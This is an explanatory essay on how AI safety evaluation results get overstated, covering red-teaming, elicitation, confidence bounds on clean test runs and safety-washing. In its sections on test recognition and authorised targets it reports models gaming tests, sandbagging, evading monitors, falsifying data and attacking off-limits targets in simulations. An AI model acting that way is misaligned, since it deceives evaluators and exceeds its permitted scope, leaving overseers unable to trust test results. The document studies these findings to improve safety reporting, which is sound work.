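# How to communicate the limits of AI safety results

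## How an honest safety result comes to be read as a guarantee

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangers before release and publish some of what they find. A safety result is a finding offered as evidence about the risk an AI system poses, such as a test score, a report from people who attacked the system, or a mathematical proof about part of it. It supports a narrow claim about one version of the system, under certain test conditions, over a certain period, but readers often conclude that the system is safe. False reassurance is confidence in a system's safety beyond what the evidence supports, whether or not anyone meant to create it.

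Safety results are now used far beyond the teams that produce them. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) writes that a laboratory typically scores a model's answers to a curated set of hostile prompts, then cites the result in safety reports and press releases as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Kaur adds that regulators have begun to treat such tests as their main empirical basis for oversight.

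### One claim in five texts

Suppose a developer safeguards its model against misuse with a classifier, a second program that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The developer hires twelve testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. They spend 300 hours and find none. Some months later, although nobody has tried to mislead anyone, a buyer for a hospital group writes in a purchasing memo that the model is "proven safe".

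| Text | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test log | Twelve testers, 300 hours over two weeks, English text through the chat window. No universal jailbreak. Two testers got a usable answer to a single blocked question. Engineers updated the classifier on day nine. | Nothing, but few people will ever read it |
| Technical report | "In 300 hours of testing, twelve testers found no universal jailbreak." The two usable answers sit in an appendix. | The day-nine update, which means that only the last five days tested the classifier that shipped; the limits to English and to the chat window |
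| Launch post | "Our safeguards withstood 300 hours of expert attack." | The word "universal", and with it the two usable answers |
| News story | "Experts fail to crack new AI model" | The hours, and the kind of misuse the safeguard covers |
| Purchasing memo | "Independently tested and proven safe" | The safeguard, the testers and the fact that this was an attempt |

Each step looks like ordinary editing. A technical report has to be shorter than a log, and editors don't put the number of testers in a headline. But by the time of the memo, the buyer is crediting the model with a property, when the log records only that testers tried something and failed. Their failure cannot establish that property, since better testers or more hours might have succeeded. What the claim covers has changed too. The testers attacked a classifier that guards against one kind of misuse, while a hospital group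 probably worries about wrong dosages and leaked patient records, which nobody tested. The word "independently" was also added along the way, although the developer hired the testers.

Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, accepts that public documents have to compress, and asks only that readers be able to retrace the main steps from the test to the judgement about risk. In the invented case, readers would need a comparator, because 300 hours means little unless they know whether the same testers broke the previous classifier in six. They would need the threshold, including what outcome would have counted as failure and what the developer would then have done. They would also need to know whether the testers faced the model with its safeguards switched on. If so, part of the safety comes from the system around the model, and a customer who gets the model without the classifier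 does not get that part. Finally, they would need to know the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The two usable answers are the best evidence of it here.

### What testers measure, and who reads it

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, divides safety evaluations into those that examine only a model's outputs and those that examine what people can do with the model. Capability tests and benchmarks belong to the first group. A capability test checks for a particular skill, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that lets testers grade many models the same way.

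In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system or its safeguards fail, often by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. A mathematical proof can settle a statement for good, but the statement covers only the properties and assumptions it spells out.

Most of these tests measure a stand-in for the risk itself. To assess whether a model would help with a biological attack, CSET explains, testers measure something intermediate, such as whether the model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning. The results also depend on who takes part. In one uplift study of biological attack planning that CSET cites, differences in the participants' expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model did. Red-teaming results can also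 change with factors such as the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis with input from over 100 experts. They warn that a red team's failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low.

A test result also depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and training, to bring out a model's full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, several attempts with the best one kept, and software that guides the model through repeated revisions. According to AISI, research indicates that such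 techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, the computing power used to build a model. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone.

Developers publish many of these results in a system card (sometimes called a model card), the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, safeguards and known risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives two reasons for publishing one. It builds public trust by giving evidence for safety claims, and it lets outsiders scrutinise the method. These aims can conflict, because a detail that helps a specialist find fault with a test may not build trust, and the developer decides which details to include.

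Readers also want different things from a safety result. Samadi observes that engineers may treat it as a signal about how the model behaves, while a company's governance staff treat it as evidence on whether the model has crossed a risk threshold. People outside the company receive it as a public statement about risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need reliable ways to check that promised safeguards exist. Most of them never see a test log. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of AI test results with separate views for research and policy readers. They write in *Evaluation Cards* that results often arrive without context, "leaving critical interpretive work to those least well positioned to perform it".

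### Three causes of false reassurance

Sometimes the author's original claim goes beyond what the test showed. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how Meta concluded from its own evaluations that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its tests had not established it, and the same reasoning would have led to a false conclusion that a stronger model was safe.

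Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake they call an abstraction error, in which someone examines one component in isolation and then treats the finding as if it settled the risk of the whole system, or of the company that runs it. For example, someone who runs a sound test of a classifier overstates the result by writing "the model" instead of "the classifier."

Other results are correct, but the author leaves out information readers need to weigh them. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research skill, then later recalculated it as about 0.72. Both figures were accurate, but they give very different impressions because the second allowed the model several attempts instead of one.

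A developer can also leave out the reasoning that connects a score to its conclusion about risk. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI's o3 matched or beat a human expert baseline on three of four biology tests. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold but did not explain why such scores put o3 below it.

Such gaps are very common. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one measure of harm for which the developer gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. *Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of existing evaluation reports, found that most omit the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Reuel and colleagues looked at more than 100,000 published results from AI evaluations of every kind, not just safety tests, and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model,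 benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where they could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, the outsiders had given 16.6% of those details and the developers none.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares AI benchmarks with car safety testing, where nobody would accept a rating based on one test run under one condition and reported only as an average. Reports may also omit the date of a test, which matters because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

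In the remaining cases the author states the result in full and other people shorten it. Samadi's main example is the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave the model a "medium" risk score for persuasion. According to the text under the label, only the model's written persuasion had reached medium, and only "marginally", while its voice persuasion was rated low. Samadi suspects that readers pass on the category more readily than the qualification. Here the qualification would have made the model look less risky, so shortening a result does not always flatter the developer.

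In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) coined the term "uncertainty laundering" to describe how a weakly supported AI output loses its original doubt as it becomes a polished document. The term also fits reports about AI systems. Press officers and journalists often remove doubt from these reports in the same way, as do colleagues who summarise them for a busy manager.

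The causes are worth separating because their remedies differ. An author who has overstated a result has to shrink the claim, and one who has left something out has to put it back. An author can guard against shortening by others only by writing caveats (statements of what a result does not show or of what it depends on) that are hard to cut. When real results are passed along, all three causes tend to be involved. In the invented case, the technical report omitted the day-nine update, the launch post overstated the result by claiming that the safeguards "withstood" an attack in which two testers got usable answers, and the reporter and the buyer shortened the account further.

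### Safety-washing

Safety-washing is the deliberate or careless use of safety work to improve a reputation. The word follows "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. A closely related term is "ethics-washing", which *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, explains as the use of ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

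That contrast suggests asking whether a bad result could have delayed the launch or changed the product. If it couldn't have, the evaluation was for show, however well the testers did their work.

False reassurance is an effect on readers, while safety-washing is a practice of organisations, and either can occur without the other. A company can safety-wash with true and well-qualified statements, for instance by promoting a respected safety team that has no say over releases. An honest team can mislead thousands of people with one badly shortened sentence. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* argues that exaggerated claims about AI models are not necessarily deliberate deception, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

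The word "careless" blurs the boundary between overstating a result and safety-washing, because a marketing team that boasts about a test without asking what it covered has done both. Still, accusing someone of safety-washing requires evidence of motive or neglect, which outsiders seldom have. Anyone with both the launch post and the technical report can show an overstatement or an omission by comparing them.

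### What the mistake changes

Bengio and colleagues report that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations to decide whether to release a model, and call these decisions highly consequential. Evaluation results also influence spending on safeguards. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If someone had changed "we could not rule this out" to "we found no proof of danger" before the results reached the decision-makers, the case for the extra safeguards would have been much weaker.

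People also scrutinize the system less, which is harder to notice. A buyer who thinks the safety question is settled does not ask for a new test when the developer ships the next version, and does not pay for monitoring or an outside review. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Outsiders have to ask for this information, which people who feel reassured seldom do.

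Reading too little safety into a result also does harm. CSET warns that overstating the results of red-teaming and uplift studies leads to decisions that don't match what the systems can do, and this applies to exaggerated danger as much as to exaggerated safety. Kaur objects to critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A clean run on a benchmark of ordinary size is strong evidence against harms that a model would produce fairly often, and Kaur argues that it would support firmer claims than developers currently make in their system cards.

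## Deciding what a result rules out

A bounded claim names the system version, threat, test conditions and period it covers. An author can build one by answering six questions from the test log, preferably before anyone writes a summary. Each unanswered question makes the claim broader.

1. Which system and version did the testers use? A product name may not settle it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how a model responds) but different safeguards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, each section names the configuration behind its results.
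2. Which safeguards were on? When outsiders ran benchmarks on Claude Fable 5, its safeguards intercepted some of the prompts. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps passed these prompts to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. Testers who used the API, the interface through which other software calls a model, got a refusal instead. Neither outcome measures what Fable 5 can do.
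3. What threat did they have in mind, and which attacker? Failing to help a beginner make a weapon is a different result from failing to help a trained virologist.
4. How hard did they try to bring out the model's ability? The answer should cover the number of attempts, the tools, the time spent improving prompts, and whether anyone fine-tuned the model, which means training it further for the task.
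5. What access did they have? For *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, researchers put the same 401 questions to one OpenAI model through the API and through the ChatGPT website. Accuracy differed by two or three percentage points between the two routes, and turning on web search lowered it by up to eight.
6. When did they run the test? The same researchers collected all their answers within one week, so that changes to the product would not blur the comparison.

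The author then writes down the nearest stronger claim that the result does not support. One way to find it is to widen the six answers one at a time (for example, to a later version, a more skilled attacker or a longer attempt) and pick the resulting claim that a hurried reader is most likely to believe.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI planted off-limits targets, known as honeypots, beside some very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model that was stuck would attack them. The launch post reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rejects the stronger claim that Astra stays within bounds on hacking work in general, because the test involved only two planted services and unusually difficult problems.

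The UK AISI's results in the same card show that the stronger claim would have been wrong, at least in simulation. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra still did so in 2 of 500.

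### Why a failure shows less than a success

If a model breaks into a test server, it has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the prompts may also have been poor, a safeguard may have blocked it, it may have needed a tool that nobody gave it, or it may have held back on purpose. The testers have to rule out all of these explanations before concluding that the model can't do it.

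Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, but they argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have got the best out of it. Their main example is Meta's hacking tests, where better software around the same model and several attempts instead of one raised the score from 5% to 100%. They add that a model can pick up a missing skill during a task from material in its prompt, so even failure on every component of a dangerous task doesn't prove the model can't do the task.

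A lower bound from a test may not show how well a model would perform in the real world. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real attackers don't choose their problems from it. Barnett and Thiergart warn that real-world performance could be much higher.

The missing upper bound matters more for some threats than for others. For misuse, testers need to find everything an attacker could get the model to do, which is less than everything it could do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, provided the testers are better than the attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version without safety training, or by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. They lose this advantage if someone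 steals the weights or the developer publishes them. It is also much easier to keep against amateurs than against a state.

The standard is far higher if the worry is that the model itself will act harmfully. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out, so testers would have to get close to the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to show that testers have done this. They also doubt that current tests can predict what future models will do, so a clean result on one version should not be applied to the next.

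These arguments rule out certainty, but some failures are still stronger evidence than others. If an afternoon of improvised prompts fails to reveal an ability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The evidence is much stronger if a skilled team fails after working for a month with a method that reliably exposes the same ability in other models.

### The assumptions behind a clean result

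A claim about danger based on a failed test also relies on assumptions. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart list three such assumptions for tests of existing models and ask when each can be defended.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Misuse by people | Harm by the model acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Testers have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly defensible, if they can find every route that attackers could find | Much harder, since a model may notice routes that people miss |
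| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the stand-in task could not do the dangerous one | Possibly defensible, with deep knowledge of the field | Unclear how, since a model may not need the skill the proxy measures |
| Elicitation | Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Possibly defensible, if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how, since testers must get near the model's true limit |

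Authors most easily overlook the assumption about proxy tasks. A model's failure on a proxy task supports a claim of safety only if the dangerous task can't be done without the proxy task. Suppose a developer finds that a model can't write convincing phishing emails, but an attacker could still use it to guess passwords. The result then rules out very little, and a claim that the model can't help with break-ins would be wrong even if the test was well run and the score correct.

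Forecasts about future models depend on seven more assumptions, according to Barnett and Thiergart. One is that milder abilities, which serve as warning signs, will appear long enough before the dangerous ones for testers to notice them.

They want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions with a justification for each, except where publication would tip off attackers, and to have outside experts review them. They also want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate. This second rule is far more contentious because they think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so it would probably halt a great deal of work immediately. An author can disclose assumptions without taking a position on whether development should stop. One line is enough, such as "We assumed that an attacker would need to complete step three", for a specialist to see exactly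 what to dispute.

### What Kaur says a test can establish

Barnett and Thiergart ask whether a model has an ability at all. In the July 2026 paper on red-teaming, Kaur mostly asks how often a model produces harm, which is easier to answer with a test. Kaur argues that any inference from a test to real use requires enough trials to separate a signal from luck, test prompts that resemble real use, and good behaviour that carries over to prompts the test did not contain.

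Kaur ranks the claims that a clean run, one with no harmful answers, can support. The weakest is an upper limit on how often the model gives harmful answers to prompts of the kind tested, and any clean run supports some limit. The stronger claims are that the result should shift a reasonable person's odds towards safety by a factor of two, ten or a hundred. Which claims a test can support depends on its size and on how rare the harm is. If a harm appears in about one in a hundred answers, a clean run on AdvBench, a public set of 520 hostile prompts, supports the tenfold shift. If it appears in only one in ten thousand, the same run supports only an upper limit of about one in 174. Some harms may be so rare that no affordable benchmark could support more than an upper limit, and Kaur says that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence.

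Red-teaming can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts, but only if the method succeeds more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of that campaign is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. If a campaign breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence of safety. To find out which kind of campaign they have, testers need to try the same method on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the method succeeds on them. Kaur also warns against inflating the number of trials, since an expert's hundred prompts, each building on the last reply, count as one trial.

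The positive control is a partial answer to Barnett and Thiergart. It replaces the claim "we tried hard" with a measured success rate, but it cannot show that testers reached a model's limit.

Kaur agrees with much of what critics of safety benchmarks say, including that small tests are imprecise and that models behave differently when someone rewords a prompt. But Kaur argues that a test can still settle a narrower question, which is a good answer to the critics' claim that the benchmarks are nearly worthless. For example, if a model gave harmful answers 1% of the time, 520 clean answers in a row would be very unlikely, provided the prompts were roughly independent of one another.

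One of the supporting comparisons is weaker than it looks. Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of one in a hundred, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with a single harmful answer. The calculation compares a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time with a safer one that does so 0.5% of the time. In 520 prompts, the first would give about five harmful answers on average and the second two or three, so a run with only one also favours the safer model, as Kaur acknowledges in passing. The comparison therefore shows that no failures is better evidence of safety than one failure, which no critic would dispute. For a test of this size, there is only a narrow range of harm rates, roughly 0.13% to 0.27%, where one failure is evidence of the more harmful model and still counts for less than a clean run. Even the safer model in Kaur's example gives a harmful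 answer once in 200 tries, which would be intolerable for help with a biological weapon.

The critics worry more about the other two requirements, and Kaur largely agrees with them. Kaur compared two benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries and found that prompts within a benchmark resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Ordinary queries are not attacks, so this does not show how far the benchmarks are from real misuse. But a clean run puts no limit on harm in use without some argument that connects the test prompts to real ones. Kaur also accepts that one reproduced example is strong evidence that a model can produce a certain output, while a clean run of any length is almost no evidence that it can't. For catastrophic harms, people often want to know whether the model can ever produce such an output.

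Kaur takes the remedy from medicine. In the early days of drug approval, regulators treated an absence of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Disasters such as thalidomide led them to demand trials large enough to detect harm, with the analysis fixed in advance. Medicine also has rules for surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. A surrogate supports a claim about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned.

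The comparison with drug trials explains why a refusal rate doesn't measure harm prevented, but it is less useful as a method to copy. Researchers can check blood pressure against strokes because strokes are common and hospitals count them, whereas nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks to check a benchmark against. An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, while a drug works the same whether or not it is in a trial.

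### When a model recognises the test

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. If they then act differently, the result describes their behaviour under test, not in use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that the error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. On tests of ability, it may cheat or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

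Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models. Because the models were asked directly, the result leaves open whether they make this distinction unprompted or act on it.

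Models sometimes note, unprompted, that they are being tested in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of a test in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the first setting. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that, given the recognition rates and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

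A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic therefore uses tools that read the internal states of its newest models, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports that the second model found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, so readers know they should adjust the results but not by how much or in which direction.

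Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 recognised tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But in November another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), reported a larger effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. When peralice added a line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It still bears on cheema's figure, because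 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the difference between 5.1 and 5.2 holds up, a reassuring result for one version may not apply to the next.

Anthropic left the full results of one test suite out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said that the scenarios were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI kept its comparison of two models but checked it by excluding every case in which either had voiced suspicion of being tested. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol across all cases, and about 57% fewer after the exclusion. That check is easy and worth copying, though it cannot catch suspicion that a model does not voice. Running the same task with and without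 a cue, as peralice did, is better because it estimates the cue's effect directly.

Sandbagging is harder to bound. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it, and repeated the finding in its short launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026). The finding is not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to.

A clean report from a monitor is weaker evidence when the model is good at avoiding detection. Anthropic says that its monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but also that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. As with any clean result, "We found no sandbagging" means only that the monitoring didn't detect any, so the author should report how often the monitor catches a model that has been instructed to sandbag. Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal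 a hidden ability, as Barnett and Thiergart note, but only where people can supply examples of the task done well.

### From raw score to bounded claim

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model, Alder 2, could take over a small company's computer network for someone with no hacking skill. Alder 2's raw score is 0 out of 24.

According to the log, testers ran the release version of Alder 2 between 3 and 21 August 2026, with its refusal training removed and no classifier. They gave it standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each of 24 simulated networks with no one defending them. Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts, but nobody fine-tuned the model. Alder 2 got a first foothold on nine networks but never reached the target files. As a positive control, the testers used the same prompts and tools with an older model that the company had specially trained for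 hacking, and it took control of 15 of the 24 networks. Alder 2 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 72 of the 240 runs. It gained a foothold in 14% of those runs and 14% of the others.

"Alder 2 cannot carry out cyberattacks" would claim too much. Alder 2 failed to take over a network, but that doesn't show it is unable to, and taking over a network is only one kind of cyberattack. The nine footholds come close to contradicting the claim.

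A version that claims too little would read: "We observed no successful takeovers, but no evaluation can rule out all risks." This is accurate but useless, because the second half would be just as true after a few hours of careless testing. It also leaves out the footholds and the control, which is the best reason to take the zero seriously.

An accurate version is longer:

"In August 2026 we tested whether Alder 2 could take over a small company's network for an unskilled attacker. We removed its refusals, gave it standard hacking tools and let it attack each of 24 undefended simulated networks ten times. It never took over a network, though it gained a foothold on nine. A model trained for hacking took over 15 with the same set-up. We conclude that an unskilled attacker using this version with similar tools would probably fail to take over a network like these. We have not shown that Alder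 2 would fail with a skilled operator, after fine-tuning or with better tools. In 30% of runs it wrote that it might be in a test. Its foothold rate was no different in those runs, but we cannot rule out that it also suspected a test in other runs without writing so."

The nearest stronger claim here is about skilled operators. It is worth naming because Alder 2 gained a foothold on nine of the 24 networks, and someone who already knows how to move through a network might need help only with getting in.

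## Calculating how much a clean test supports

A model that fails occasionally can still pass a test without a single failure. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of some kind of request. If the trials are independent, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. By convention, the upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

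p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a test of n prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is close to 3/n for all but the smallest tests, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 0 failures in 1,000 prompts, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or about 3,000 harmful answers in a million similar requests. It could also be far lower, or zero.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a model failing once in 1,000 passes |
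|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | less than 0.01% |

Testers can use the formula before the test to decide how large it should be. To get the bound down to 0.1%, they need about 3,000 clean trials. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

The usual error bar doesn't work for a clean test. It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples, and its width depends on how much the scores vary. If every answer passes, the scores don't vary, so the error bar has zero width and the developer appears to know the failure rate exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and consider the exact Clopper-Pearson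 interval, which Kaur asks developers to print, too wide in practice. This disagreement hardly matters for a clean run. With 1,000 clean prompts, the formula above, which is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, gives 0.3%. A Bayesian who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely gets 1 − 0.05^(1/1001), which also rounds to 0.3%. It matters more whether the author quotes a one-sided bound, as here, or the top of a two-sided 95% interval, which would be 0.37%.

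Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes much more data. Kaur calculates that if the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, AdvBench, with its 520 prompts, would detect the improvement only 22.6% of the time. This chance of detecting a real difference is called statistical power, and raising it to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. Asking both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question can reveal differences several times smaller, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates how many questions a comparison needs. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, including those a developer might prefer not to report.

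### When 1,000 prompts are really about 95

Developers often write a few dozen templates and fill in each one many times, changing the chemical or the cover story. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so the later versions add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. A ρ of 0 means that results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and a ρ of 1 means that all versions of a template get the same result.

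Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, with 20 prompts each and a within-template correlation (ρ) of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the prompts carry about as much information as 95 independent ones (1,000/10.5). The upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 3.1%.

This method is rough, as Kaur acknowledges, because the design effect describes the spread of an average, not the chance of a perfect score. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates and gives a bound of about 1.7% with the same figures. The rough method gives a higher, more conservative bound in this case, but both bounds are more than five times the naive one.

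The bound depends heavily on ρ, which varies widely between tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ at about 0.74 for school maths problems built from templates and about 0.04 for programming tasks taken from the same code repository. Neither is a safety test, but in the example above a ρ of 0.74 would give a bound of 4.4%, and a ρ of 0.04 would give 0.5%. Qiu also drew 100 maths problems at a time, either from 100 templates or from ten. With ten templates, the scores varied more than three times as much from draw to draw, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

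Kaur's reporting template requests an estimate of ρ from the run itself or an upper limit, and Kaur says developers already have most of the data needed to fill it in. A clean run can't provide the estimate, because without failures there is no way to see whether they cluster. Qiu takes the estimate from other results instead. On the programming benchmark, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict how much a typical new system's scores would vary, usually within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. A developer could similarly estimate ρ from the results of an older model that failed some of the prompts.

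Asking the same prompt again does not produce a new independent trial. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the prompts reduces uncertainty about performance on the benchmark, but only new questions show how much results vary across the wider population.

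A report therefore has to state what it counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response worse than a reference refusal for four of 328 prompts. That supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many were worse than the refusal, so readers can't work out from the card how often a user would receive one.

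A test can have far fewer independent cases than runs. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) ran nearly 3.5 million simulated episodes to study a method for detecting faults. For false alarms, they counted only the study's 20 separate components as independent. None of the 20 produced a lasting false alarm, so they reported an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of such alarms.

### No universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours

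Red teams often report their effort in hours instead of prompts. Anthropic, for example, reported that a bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A similar calculation works if testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT), and setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/T. For 1,000 hours, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one universal jailbreak every 333 hours.

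If testers attack a safeguard for 1,000 hours without breaking it, that is good evidence that it isn't weak. A safeguard that testers could break once every 100 hours on average would survive that long only about once in 22,000 tests. But a safeguard with a rate of 0.0003 breaks per hour, a tenth of the bound, would pass the test about 74% of the time. If 500 people then each attacked it for ten hours after launch, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%, even though the test was honest and its result correct.

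The developer might want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a break in those 5,000 hours is below 5%. On the same assumptions, supporting that claim would take about 292,000 clean hours of testing, far more than any ordinary bug bounty provides, so the developer would need other evidence.

The calculation assumes that the attackers are as skilled as the testers. If they find jailbreaks three times as fast, the 78% becomes 99%. It also assumes a constant rate, but attackers get better with practice, and new techniques and better AI tools arrive after the test ends. The developer can lower the rate by monitoring use and fixing weaknesses. Finally, the calculation covers only the first success, but once someone posts a universal jailbreak online, other people can use it without having to search for one.

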